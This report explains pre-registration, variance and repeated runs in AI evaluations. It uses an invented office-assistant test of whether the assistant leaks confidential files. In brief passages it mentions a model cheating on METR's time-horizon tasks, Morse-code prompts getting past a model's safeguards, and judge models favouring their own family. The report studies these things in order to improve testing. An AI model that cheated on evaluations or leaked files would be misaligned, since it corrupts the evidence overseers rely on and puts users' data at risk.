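# Pre-registered, repeated evaluation of AI systems and the weight of a single result

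## Why one evaluation result can mislead

To evaluate an AI system, testers give it a set of tasks, record what it does and score the record against a standard. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, open questions whose answers a second AI model grades against a marking scheme, or long jobs that the system carries out on a computer by itself. Developers, governments and outside firms run such tests, usually to inform a decision such as whether to release a system. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, describes four techniques it uses: automated question sets, tests of agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own), sessions in which experts probe a model by hand, and studies that compare people working with the model against people working without it. The institute considers the science too young for these techniques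 to certify a system as safe, and it advises against making strong claims from automated tests alone.

Capability tests measure what a system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". The paper distinguishes having a capability from showing it on a given occasion. A system may fail a test only because the tester asked badly, so evaluators work on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and effort to bring out what a system can do.

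*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do, its capability, from what it tends to do, its propensity. Both can affect performance on the same task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a system with high communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks than its skills alone would suggest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for testing both capability and propensity when judging danger, but acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. For example, researchers discovered only after one system's release that it would consistently give bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code.

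One clean success is good evidence that a system has a capability. But a propensity is a rate, and one instance shows only that the rate is above zero. To learn whether a system misbehaves once in ten occasions or once in a thousand, a tester has to count instances over many trials, and that count varies by chance from one set of trials to the next.

### The office assistant

This report uses an invented example from here on. A company wants to give its staff an AI assistant that reads mail, manages calendars and moves documents. The company forbids it to send a confidential file to an outside address without first asking the person it works for. A tester writes 100 small mock-office scenarios, each containing a request. In one, a supplier wants a price list by noon, and the only copy is in a confidential folder. The assistant can finish the job by breaking the rule, or it can stop and ask.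 The tester runs the assistant through all 100 scenarios and counts how many times it breaks the rule.

This is a propensity test, since nobody doubts that the assistant can attach a file to a message. The 100 requests are a sample of those a real office produces. The tester wants to know how often the assistant would do so across all such requests, and whether the company can accept that rate.

### The vocabulary of a test

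An *item* is one test question, task or scenario, so each of the 100 scenarios is an item. A *run* is one complete pass of the system through a set of items. A *round* is a planned batch of one or more runs that the tester scores and reports together. For example, a teacher who has a pupil take the same exam on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and decides the grade after Friday, has held one round of three runs. After each round, the tester applies the *decision rule*, a statement of which results lead to which conclusion or action.

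Most decision rules contain a *threshold*, the score at which a result becomes a cause for concern. If a round's result reaches the threshold, the tester *flags* the system; otherwise, the tester *clears* it. Either verdict can be wrong. A *false alarm* occurs when the tester flags a system whose behaviour is acceptable, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke detector. A *miss* occurs when the tester clears a system whose behaviour is unacceptable, as when the detector fails to go off during a fire. Making the detector more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms, and a tester who moves a threshold without doing more testing faces the same trade-off.

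The *standard error* is how far chance typically moves a measured score from the value it estimates. If a country is evenly split between two candidates, a random poll of 1,000 voters will typically miss 50% by about 1.6 percentage points, even if the pollsters make no mistakes.

The *prior probability* of a claim is how likely someone judges it to be before taking a result into account, and the *posterior probability* is how likely they judge it afterwards. A walker who puts the chance of rain at 30% over breakfast, then sees black clouds and puts it at 70%, has a prior of 30% and a posterior of 70%. How far the clouds ought to move her is a matter for Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds (the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false):

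posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the result is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. A result that is equally probable under both has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's view of which is true.

### How a single count goes wrong

Chance is the most obvious source of error. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the assistant may break the rule on an item today and follow it tomorrow, and a different set of 100 items could have given a different count. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore distinguishes accuracy on a fixed test from accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. If the assistant's true rate is 5 violations in 100 and the items are independent, about one run in eight will show 2 or fewer violations and about one in eight will show 8 or more, so a single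 run can make the assistant look better or worse than it is.

Choices that the tester makes after seeing the data bias the result in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose a tester counts 6 violations, then rereads the transcripts, drops two items as badly worded and decides that one violation was harmless, which leaves 3. Each change may be justified, but if the tester would have changed nothing after a count of 2, the result is biased towards making the system look safe.

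The test itself may also be faulty. An automatic grader may miss a file that the assistant pasted into the body of a message. The assistant may also have seen the test items during training, and *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) notes that models may score higher on test contents they have already seen than on unseen ones. Running the same test more times would not correct either fault.

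### Where the remedies came from

The mathematics of testing in stages dates from the Second World War. The US military judged new ordnance by firing it thousands of times. An officer remarked to W. Allen Wallis, who directed the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, that an experienced observer could often tell far sooner if a new design was much better or much worse than hoped. In 1943, Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman worked on whether a mechanical rule could do as well. They concluded that the problem might be beyond them and took it to their colleague Abraham Wald. According to a 1950 letter by Wallis, cited in the blog Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), Wald first phoned to say that such tests would probably be less powerful than existing ones. A day later he phoned again to say that they were more powerful and that he could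 explain how to make them.

Wald's method, the sequential probability ratio test, weighs the accumulated evidence after every observation and stops once it favours one hypothesis strongly enough, so testing takes longer when the evidence is close. Harold Freeman, who had studied under Wald, credits Walter Bartky and George Barnard with parts of the idea in *Abraham Wald* (2008), his entry for the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences. He credits Wald with the first general solution, in 1943, which the US government kept classified until after the war. Wald published the work openly in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) and in a book in 1947. For evaluators of AI systems, the lesson is to set the stopping rule before testing, because the chances of a false alarm and of a miss follow from that rule. A tester who simply stops when the results look right cannot state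 those chances.

Medicine addresses selective reporting by registering trials publicly before they start. Drug developers had a strong incentive to show that their products worked, and unfavorable trials tended to go unreported. With a public register, a reader who sees that ten trials began but finds only three results can ask about the other seven. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register, gives the following dates in its *History, Policies, and Laws*. Congress first required registration in 1997, for certain trials of drugs against serious or life-threatening diseases, and the site opened on February 29, 2000. In 2005 an international committee of medical journal editors made registration a condition of publication. A 2007 law added a requirement to submit summary results for certain trials, with fines of up to $10,000 a day. In 2008 the World Medical Association amended its Declaration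 of Helsinki to require researchers to register every trial before recruiting the first subject.

Psychology adopted the same remedy later, after many published findings failed to replicate. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals, registering each protocol in advance and using the original materials where it could get them. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result (roughly, one that would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect). Only 36% of the replications did. If all the original effects had been real and accurately measured, the collaboration would have expected about 89 significant replications, but it got 35. The average effect halved, from a correlation of 0.40 to 0.20.

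A replication can fail by chance or because some unnoticed condition differed, so the collaboration warns against taking this result as proof that two thirds of the original findings were false. It mainly suspects that small studies, combined with a habit of publishing the positive ones, filled the literature with inflated effects. The collaboration also found that replications succeeded more often when the original evidence was stronger, so the original results did not all deserve equal trust, even though all had counted as positive findings. The p-value of a study is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect, so a small p-value means strong evidence. Where the original p-value was below 0.001, 20 of 32 replications succeeded. Where it was above 0.04, close to the customary limit of 0.05, 2 of 11 did.

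A successful replication doesn't settle what a finding means, either. The Open Science Collaboration points out that if the original result had some other explanation, the same explanation could account for the replication, and only different kinds of investigation can tell them apart. The same applies to the office assistant, because the fault in its grader would recur in every replication.

Psychologists turned to *pre-registration*, in which researchers make a dated record, before the results exist, of what they will test and how they will score and interpret it. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites early evidence that pre-registered studies report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This fits the idea that pre-registration curbs wishful analysis, but researchers who choose to pre-register may also differ from those who do not,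 for instance in the hypotheses they are willing to test.

### How AI evaluation took them up

Machine learning already had its own safeguard, the held-out test set, which developers keep separate from the training data. Vaccaro argues that it helps little in experiments on how a system behaves, where the experiment is itself the evaluation and researchers write the prompts specifically for it. Researchers can also run another version of such an experiment in seconds and for cents, whereas a psychologist has to recruit more people to try another version of a study. The discarded versions of an AI experiment don't appear in the published paper.

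To show how much a researcher's choices can change a result, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of a study of anchoring, which is the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a later estimate towards it. The versions differed in details such as the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers, and their results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher who picked among them afterwards could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. The simulation does not measure how often researchers do this.

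AI evaluators began to borrow from the older fields in earnest in the mid-2020s, though a first case is hard to name. The AI Security Institute began testing in November 2023 and, about a year later, set itself the goal of defining in advance which results would count as above a threshold. In May 2025, RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* gathered practices for testing general-purpose AI (GPAI) from statistics, psychology, economics and biology. Many proposals for pre-registration itself followed in 2026. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a step-by-step protocol and explicitly compares AI testing with medicine, arguing that companies that test their own systems have the same incentive as drug developers to report only flattering results.

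P-hacking is the habit of trying analyses until one of them comes out significant. To guard against it, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing language models, registered the final protocol on March 25, 2026, and then applied it to six models. All six came out after registration, so the protocol could not have been tuned to their answers.

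Practice lags well behind the proposals. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until the end of March 2026, NIST said consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme for AI tests, includes a field for whether a test's developers publicly registered its design before building it. According to *PRML*, a funding application for software to make such commitments checkable, the scheme's own survey of 635 benchmarks found this field filled in for 0.0% of them. The applicant has an interest in showing that this gap exists, and an empty field may mean only that a registration went unrecorded.

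## How much results change when a test is repeated

A tester who plans several rounds first needs to know how much the score varies when the system stays the same. Suppose the office assistant breaks the rule in 6 of 100 scenarios on Monday and in 3 of 100 on Thursday. Someone may have changed the assistant in between, or the score may normally vary that much. The tester has to repeat the test to find out how much variation is normal, and the answer depends on what differs between repeats.

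### Five sources of variation

The most familiar source of variation is the model's random choice of words. The model writes in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words), and a setting called temperature controls how randomly each one is chosen. In a long task, one early token can affect everything after it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of one model on the same software problem that matched for 93 tokens and then differed in a single phrase. One run then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

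Those two runs were at temperature 0, where the model always takes the likeliest token and should, in theory, give the same answer every time. But the computers that serve a model may add up numbers in a different order from one request to the next, and the tiny rounding differences can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, tested a small open model on 25,282 items and then repeated the evaluation in four ways that should have made no difference: the same command again, other serving software, one processor instead of eight, and another type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the items changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy moved by at most 0.14 percentage points, although it moved by 0.53 points on one of the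 smaller tests in the collection. Kübler and colleagues also cite work in which the deviations reached 9% for models that reason at length before answering.

Results depend on which items are in the test. A set with many urgent requests from suppliers will produce more violations than a set full of meeting invitations. Wording matters too. Bjarnason and colleagues cite several studies in which performance shifted substantially after changes that kept the meaning, such as different spacing, punctuation or order of examples.

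If a second AI model marks the transcripts, it may pass a borderline transcript on one reading and fail it on the next. Two judges may also differ in a consistent direction, which a tester who uses only one judge will not see. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) had two AI models compare the same pairs of coding sessions. In each pair, one agent ran on a model from the first judge's family and the other on a model from the second's. The judges picked different winners in 23% of the 157 comparisons. Each judge picked the agent from its own family in 18% of comparisons, and each picked the other agent in 5%.

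### The variance formula

The variance of a set of values is their average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the values. The standard error of a score is its standard deviation over many repeats of the test.

Suppose a tester runs n items R times each and averages all the outcomes. Each item has its own probability p of producing a violation. The *between-item variance* measures how much p differs from one item to another. The *within-item variance* measures how much the outcome of a single item changes from run to run. For a yes-or-no outcome this is p(1 − p), averaged over the items. If the items are a random sample and the runs of each item are independent, then:

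variance of the score = (between-item variance)/n + (within-item variance)/(nR)

Averaging R runs of one item divides its run-to-run variance by R but does not change p, which is a property of the item. Averaging over n items then divides both the run-to-run variance and the variance in p between items by n. Adding items therefore reduces the total variance, while adding runs reduces only the run-to-run part.

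Suppose 90% of requests to the office assistant never lead to a violation and the other 10% do so half the time, for an overall violation rate of 5%. The between-item variance is 0.1 × 0.5² − 0.05² = 0.0225, and the within-item variance is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. One run of 100 scenarios then has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Five runs of the same scenarios reduce it to 1.7 points, but even a million runs would leave it at 1.5, because they would still cover only 100 scenarios. Running 500 different scenarios once each, which takes as many trials as the five runs, would reduce it to 1.0 point.

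Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both variances on real systems. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from the programming site LeetCode, with two versions of the prompt and five runs of each, and had the site's own checker accept or reject all 15,840 answers. The formula implies that unlimited reruns can divide the variance of a one-run score by at most 1 + (within-item variance)/(between-item variance). Zhou and colleagues call this limit the variance ceiling. Across the 14 models they ran with consistent settings, it ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34.

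A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of a score, and intervals built this way should contain the true value 95% of the time. Unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 2% to 23% for these models, and by 14% for the median model. The gain is small because, on average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and they expect that repetition could narrow the interval more on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty.

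Longer tasks can behave very differently. Podivilov and colleagues ran one mid-range model five times through 32 simulated coding sessions. The model passed the formal checks every time in 15 sessions, never in 1 session, and only sometimes in the other 16. A tester can estimate both variances from counts like these:

1. For each session, multiply the share of passes by the share of failures and by R/(R − 1), which is 5/4 here. A session with 2 passes in 5 gives 0.4 × 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.3.
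2. Average the results over all sessions. This gives a within-item variance of about 0.128.
3. Calculate the variance of the 32 pass shares, which is about 0.100. Some of this is leftover run-to-run noise, so subtract 0.128/5. This leaves a between-item variance of about 0.074.

The ceiling for this model is then about 2.7, so unlimited repetition could narrow the interval by 39%. The estimate is rough, partly because the 32 sessions cover only 16 scenarios, each run with two simulated users. Still, reruns would help much more here than on the LeetCode problems.

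A single run can't separate the two variances, so Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs. In their checks, estimates of the ceiling from such pilots were off by 0.18 to 0.27 on average. A pilot of that size is enough to distinguish a ceiling of 1.3 from one of 2.7, but not from one of 1.5.

New items also cost money, since someone has to write each scenario and check that the grader handles it properly. Zhou and colleagues show that a fixed budget buys the most precision when the number of runs per item is

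R = √[(within-item variance / between-item variance) × (cost of a new item / cost of a run)]

The best number of runs per office scenario is about five if a new scenario costs 25 times as much as a run, and one if it costs no more than a run. Reruns add less on the LeetCode problems, so a new problem would have to cost roughly 70 to 90 times as much as a run for five runs to be best. This calculation covers the design of one round; the number of rounds also depends on the stopping rule.

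### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

So far the tester has wanted to know about office requests in general, but sometimes only the listed scenarios matter, as when a company checks whether last night's update changed the assistant's behaviour on its standard test. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's February 2026 publication AI 800-3, calls accuracy on a fixed test *benchmark accuracy* and accuracy across similar questions *generalized accuracy*. For benchmark accuracy, the choice of items adds no error because the tester wants to know only about those items, so the between-item term drops out of the formula and leaves (within-item variance)/(nR).

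With five runs of the 100 office scenarios, the standard error is 0.7 points for that fixed list and 1.7 points for requests in general. More runs can bring the first error arbitrarily close to zero, but they can't bring the second below 1.5 points. A report that gives the score as "5%, plus or minus 1.4 points" therefore has to state whether the margin applies to the fixed list or to requests in general.

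For 500 different scenarios, the usual formula for a proportion gives a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/500), or 1.0 point. A common mistake is to use the same calculation for five runs of 100 scenarios, as if they were 500 independent observations. The result is then too small for requests in general and too large for the fixed list. If each scenario gave the same outcome on every run, the last four runs would add no information, yet this calculation would still cut the width of the interval by more than half.

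When Zhou and colleagues pooled all the runs, the intervals were typically 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the 99 problems themselves. In simulated data resembling three of their models, the pooled "95%" intervals contained the generalized accuracy only 60% to 72% of the time. With correct intervals, they could not distinguish between the two models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking of 16 models.

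The tester can calculate the standard error for generalized accuracy by averaging the runs of each item, then dividing the standard deviation of the n item averages by √n, where n is the number of items. This standard error is valid however many times each item is run.

NIST also recommends a more complex method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates how difficult each question is and how capable each system is. When NIST tried it on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, it often gave more precise estimates than the simpler methods, though it needs more assumptions. It also separates variation between questions from variation between runs. For example, a group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about small tables and a set of puzzles about valid arguments. On the argument puzzles, their results varied more from run to run and less between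 questions, so reruns would help more there.

When a tester compares two systems on the same items, much of the variation between items cancels out, because an item that is hard for one system tends to be hard for the other. Kübler and colleagues used such a comparison to test a version of their small model that stored part of its working data in a more compressed form. Its accuracy was 0.79 points lower. By their calculation, a tester who treats two such scores as independent typically overstates the uncertainty of the difference by a factor of about 2.2, and so may dismiss a real decline as noise. They looked only at the items on which the two versions disagreed. Their percentages imply that there were about 2,280 such items and that the compressed version did worse on about 1,240 of them. If compression had done no harm, the probability of it doing worse on at least that many would have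 been about 1 in 60,000.

### What repeated runs have shown

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the largest of the repeat-run studies. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests that check each repair. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software through which a model uses tools) and two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, which produced 60,000 recorded attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation for any pairing of model and scaffold.

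Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that an improvement of 2 or 3 points between single runs may be noise. They calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a tester needs about nine runs of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. Since every run used the same 500 problems, nine runs would not show that the better system also leads by 2 points on other software problems.

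*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat et al., 2026) reports much wider variation. The researchers ran one model 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks that require an agent to use software tools. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. In every run, an AI judge wrote new marking criteria for each task and applied them, so the spread reflects variation in both the agent and the judge. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two would require scoring the same trajectories repeatedly. They also promote their own benchmark, which relies less on AI judges, so they have an interest in finding this one unstable.

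The score on a 95-task test varies between runs even with a perfectly consistent judge. If every task were an independent trial with a 69.4% chance of success, the score's standard deviation would be √(0.694 × 0.306/95), or about 4.7 percentage points. Independent tasks with fixed chances of success could not produce more than this at that average, and they would produce less if the model nearly always solved some tasks and almost never solved others. New criteria for each task would not by themselves push the figure above 4.7, because their effects would vary independently from task to task. A true standard deviation above 4.7 would mean that something affected many tasks together, such as a tool that failed throughout one run or a judge that was stricter throughout another.

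However, 23 runs are too few to show whether the excess is real. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly lie anywhere between 4.2 and 7.6 points, a range that includes 4.7. Each task's pass rate would allow a sharper comparison, because it would replace 4.7 with the figure for these particular tasks.

Singh and Vempati (2026), in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, report little variation between runs. Their 28 tasks ask a model to write input for particle physics software or interpret its output, and a fixed program marks the answers. They ran ten models five times each. On a score that gives partial credit, the standard deviation averaged 1.3 points out of 100. The number of tasks passed outright varied more, with an average standard deviation of 0.94 tasks, equivalent to 3.4 points out of 100. One wrong field can turn a pass into a failure while lowering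 the partial-credit score only slightly.

Averaging several measures also makes a score look steadier. Podivilov and colleagues combine six measures into one index. Its standard deviation over the five runs was only 0.94 points out of 100, but half of the 32 sessions did not give the same pass-or-fail result every time. For a rule such as the ban on sending confidential files, the tester needs to know how much the pass-or-fail result varies.

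Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from how they report variation. The gap between the best and worst score grows with the number of runs. For normally distributed scores, it averages about 3.1 standard deviations over ten runs and 3.9 over 23, so the gaps of 6.0 points in Bjarnason and colleagues and 18.9 points in Vaghasiya and colleagues are not directly comparable. The standard deviation across reruns of the same items is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so the last column of the table converts each result to a test of 100 items, assuming that items vary independently within a run.

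| Study | Items in one run | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Same, for 100 items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 99 programming problems | 1.1 to 3.0 (from the within-item variance) | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Singh and Vempati | 28 physics software tasks, passes only | 3.4 (average) | 1.8 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 500 software problems | 0.7 to 1.8 | 1.6 to 4.0 |
| Podivilov and colleagues | 32 coding sessions, formal checks only | 6.3 (from the within-item variance) | 3.6 |
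| Vaghasiya and colleagues | 95 tool-use tasks | 5.4 | 5.3 |

On this scale, results on the physics tasks, which seemed stable, vary about as much as those of the steadiest software agent. The remaining differences are consistent with chance affecting results more on longer tasks. Models gave a single answer per item on the LeetCode and physics tests, while agents worked through many steps in the other three studies. But the studies also differ in models, temperatures and scoring, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of task length.

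The 2% to 23% reported by Zhou and colleagues is the share of the uncertainty about performance on new problems that reruns could remove. A model can have a low percentage because its answers hardly change between runs, because the problems differ greatly in difficulty, or for both reasons.

### What a repeat should vary

Repeating a test reveals only the variation that comes from whatever differs between repeats. In the simplest repeat, the tester doesn't rerun the assistant but has the judge score the same transcripts again, which isolates the judge's randomness. Other kinds of repeat let more sources of variation differ.

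| Kind of repeat | What it samples | What usually stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Same items again | The model's random choices, the judge's randomness, small effects of the serving environment | Items, wording, choice of judge |
| Reworded items | All of these, plus wording | The underlying situations, choice of judge |
| Fresh items | The model's choices, the judge's randomness, small serving effects, plus the choice of items | The method of writing items, general instructions, choice of judge |
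| Another team | Potentially all five sources, plus the first tester's habits and decisions | Whatever the teams share, such as a public set of items or the same judge |

The effect of wording is easy to overlook because an assistant normally receives the same general instructions, called a system prompt, before every scenario. If a different phrasing of those instructions would change its behaviour in every scenario, adding scenarios or runs will not reveal this, so the tester has to try several phrasings.

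Zhou and colleagues compared a detailed prompt with a minimal one. Most models' scores barely differed, but one model scored 54.1% with the detailed prompt and 48.3% with the minimal one. They calculate that 99 problems are too few to reliably detect prompt effects smaller than about 5 points, so the small differences do not show that wording has no effect. Singh and Vempati used one wording for each task and note that their repeated runs do not measure sensitivity to paraphrases, system prompts or provider updates.

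None of these studies had an independent team repeat the evaluation from scratch, so they do not show how much a tester's own choices add to the variation in results. Vaccaro's simulated anchoring studies suggest that these choices can add a lot. If two teams disagree, they may have trouble finding out why, since they probably differed in many ways at once. Agreement between two teams is stronger evidence than agreement between two runs by one team, though it would not reveal a fault that both teams share.

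In a useful pilot for the office assistant, the tester would run the 100 scenarios three times, have the judge score one set of transcripts twice more, and try a few phrasings of the system prompt on the same scenarios. The three runs give the between-item and within-item variances, and the rescoring shows how much of the within-item variance comes from the judge. If the judge accounts for most of it, clearer marking criteria may reduce the noise with less effort than extra runs of the assistant. If most of the variance is between items, the tester should write more scenarios. If the phrasing of the system prompt changes the score by several points, later rounds should use the phrasing the company will deploy, or a sample of phrasings if it has not chosen one.

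## What to fix in writing before the first round

After the pilot, the tester of the office assistant knows roughly how much the score varies and where the variation comes from. The tester then writes the plan, which has to settle every choice that could change the result. Otherwise, the tester can make the remaining choices after seeing the results, in whichever way suits them. Vaccaro lists 31 such choices in experiments with AI systems, from which model version to use to how to treat refusals.

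Carro and colleagues divide an evaluation into six phases: setting goals, designing the test, planning the project, collecting data, analysing the data and drawing conclusions. The tester registers the plan at the end of the planning phase and, at the end of the evaluation, files a report that explains every departure from it. The registration can be public, or a trusted outside party can hold it privately. Carro and colleagues recommend the protocol for evaluations that will serve as evidence, as in an audit. They consider it a poor fit for tests on very short deadlines, open-ended exploration and routine tests with settled methods.

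In the protocol, the tester starts the analysis phase by exploring the results for unexpected patterns and adjusting the analysis plan. This step needs care, because a tester who changes the rule for counting violations at that point loses the protection of the plan, even if the final report gives a reason. It is safer to carry out the registered analysis unchanged and report anything new separately.

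### The claim and the system

The plan first states the claim being tested and the decision that depends on it. Carro and colleagues ask for both because many testers decide what to measure without stating why.

Vaccaro also asks researchers to label each analysis as confirmatory (testing a claim fixed in advance) or exploratory (looking for new ideas). The tester might explore whether urgent requests lead to more violations. If they seem to, the result is a reason to run a new registered test, because a tester who looks at enough subgroups will find one that stands out by chance.

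The plan then identifies the system. Vaccaro asks for the full identifier, such as gpt-4-0125-preview, because a provider may offer several versions under a name like "GPT-4". Providers can also change a model's behaviour without changing its name, so the tester should record the dates of access and keep complete logs. For a model that anyone can download, the tester records which file they used and whether it was compressed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state which safety measures were active during the test. A model tested with its safeguards on may look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

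### Prompts, settings and budget

Vaccaro asks for the exact text of every prompt. The settings include the temperature and any similar controls. The budget limits the system's tokens, steps, tool calls and time. A tight budget can make a system look safe, because an assistant that runs out of steps before it reaches the email never breaks the rule.

Vaccaro's anchoring simulation, described earlier, varied these kinds of choices. Its 2,430 versions combined nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6 on its index of anchoring, while the versions ranged from well below 0 to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all show the effect and present their agreement as a robustness check.

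The full range overstates how far a careful researcher could shift the result, because each version used only one question. Averaging over all five questions would narrow the range somewhat, but a researcher could still shift the result through the choice of models, prompts and outlier rules.

A tester who wants to try several prompts can register all of them, along with a rule for combining the results. For example, if the company has not settled on a system prompt for the office assistant, the tester can list four candidates and promise to report the average and the worst. Vaccaro allows this only if the tester reports every version on the list, including those with inconvenient results.

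### Items and scoring

The tester states how many scenarios the test will use, where they came from and how they were chosen. The scenarios themselves usually have to stay private, since future models could train on them if they were published. The tester can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character. An auditor who later receives the file can recompute the string to confirm that nobody changed the scenarios. When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show them to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and print its statement in the report.

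The scoring rule has to define a violation precisely enough that two readers would usually agree on whether a transcript contains one. For example, it should settle whether an assistant that pastes half of a confidential price list into a message has sent the file. If an AI model does the scoring, Vaccaro asks for its version, its prompt and a procedure for when the judge refuses to answer or judges disagree.

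### Exclusions and retries

Some attempts will end without a usable result. Suppose the office assistant breaks the rule in 4 of 100 scenarios, follows it in 86 and times out in 10. The violation rate is 4% if the timeouts count as clean, 4.4% if they are left out and 14% if they count as violations. A tester who retries only the failures gives the system extra chances to produce the hoped-for result.

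METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, faced a harder version of this problem in June 2026, when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated, and a tester can count a cheating run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating, and METR did not regard the figures as robust. Changing how one kind of behaviour was scored changed the estimate more than twentyfold, far more than the run-to-run variation in the previous section.

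No plan can foresee every way of cheating. The tester can still write down in advance that cheating runs will be scored as failures in the main result, that two people who do not know the overall score will decide which runs count as cheating, and that the report will also show what the result would be if cheating runs were handled in other ways.

### Rounds, pilots and the promise to report

The plan fixes the number of rounds and the decision rule, and states both as numbers. Later sections explain how to choose them. The design may adapt to early results if the tester states the conditions beforehand. Vaccaro, for example, describes a researcher who will switch to a reserve set of harder items if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

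The pilot history records how many prompts the tester tried, on which models, and whether any early result influenced the claim. A tester who tries 15 prompts, which is normal when developing a test, may keep the fifteenth because it produced the expected pattern. A reader who knows about the other 14 will trust the result less.

Finally, the tester promises to report every round. At a true violation rate of 5%, about one in eight runs of 100 scenarios shows 2 or fewer violations, as calculated earlier. A tester who holds five rounds of one run each and reports only the best has about a 47% chance of reporting 2 or fewer.

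In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and the errors in their scores were independent and normally distributed, the best score would exceed the true value by about two standard errors on average. Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine, but readers who see one score can't tell how much. McCaslin and colleagues warn that similar practices could spread to safety tests.

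### A sample entry

A short plan for the office assistant could look like this. The company and its details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and use | Estimate how often the assistant sends confidential material to an outside address without asking. The company will use the result to decide whether to give the assistant to its staff. |
| System | Full model identifier from the provider's list; mail, calendar and document tools as in the planned release; standard safety filters on; dates of access in the log. |
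| Prompts | The company's system prompt, attached in full, with no further instructions. |
| Settings and budget | Temperature 1.0; at most 40 tool calls and 10 minutes per scenario. |
| Items | 100 scenarios, none of them from the pilot. The hash of the file is attached. A colleague outside the team holds the file until testing starts. |
| Scoring | A violation occurs when any part of a confidential file reaches an outside address, as an attachment, a link or pasted text, before the user agrees. The judge model's version and prompt are attached. Two people check every transcript that the judge marks as a violation and 20 random others. |
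| Exclusions and retries | One retry if the mail server fails. After a second failure, the scenario counts as unfinished, unless a violation has already occurred. The main rate leaves out unfinished scenarios; the report also gives the rate with all of them counted as violations. |
| Rounds and decision rule | The number of rounds, the threshold and the action that follows each verdict, all entered before registration. |
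| Pilot history | Three runs of 100 pilot scenarios, two extra scorings of one set of transcripts and four phrasings of the system prompt. All counts are attached. |
| Exploratory analysis | Whether urgent requests lead to more violations. |
| Reporting | The tester will report every round that starts, including any that break down. |

### Why a date stamp is weak evidence

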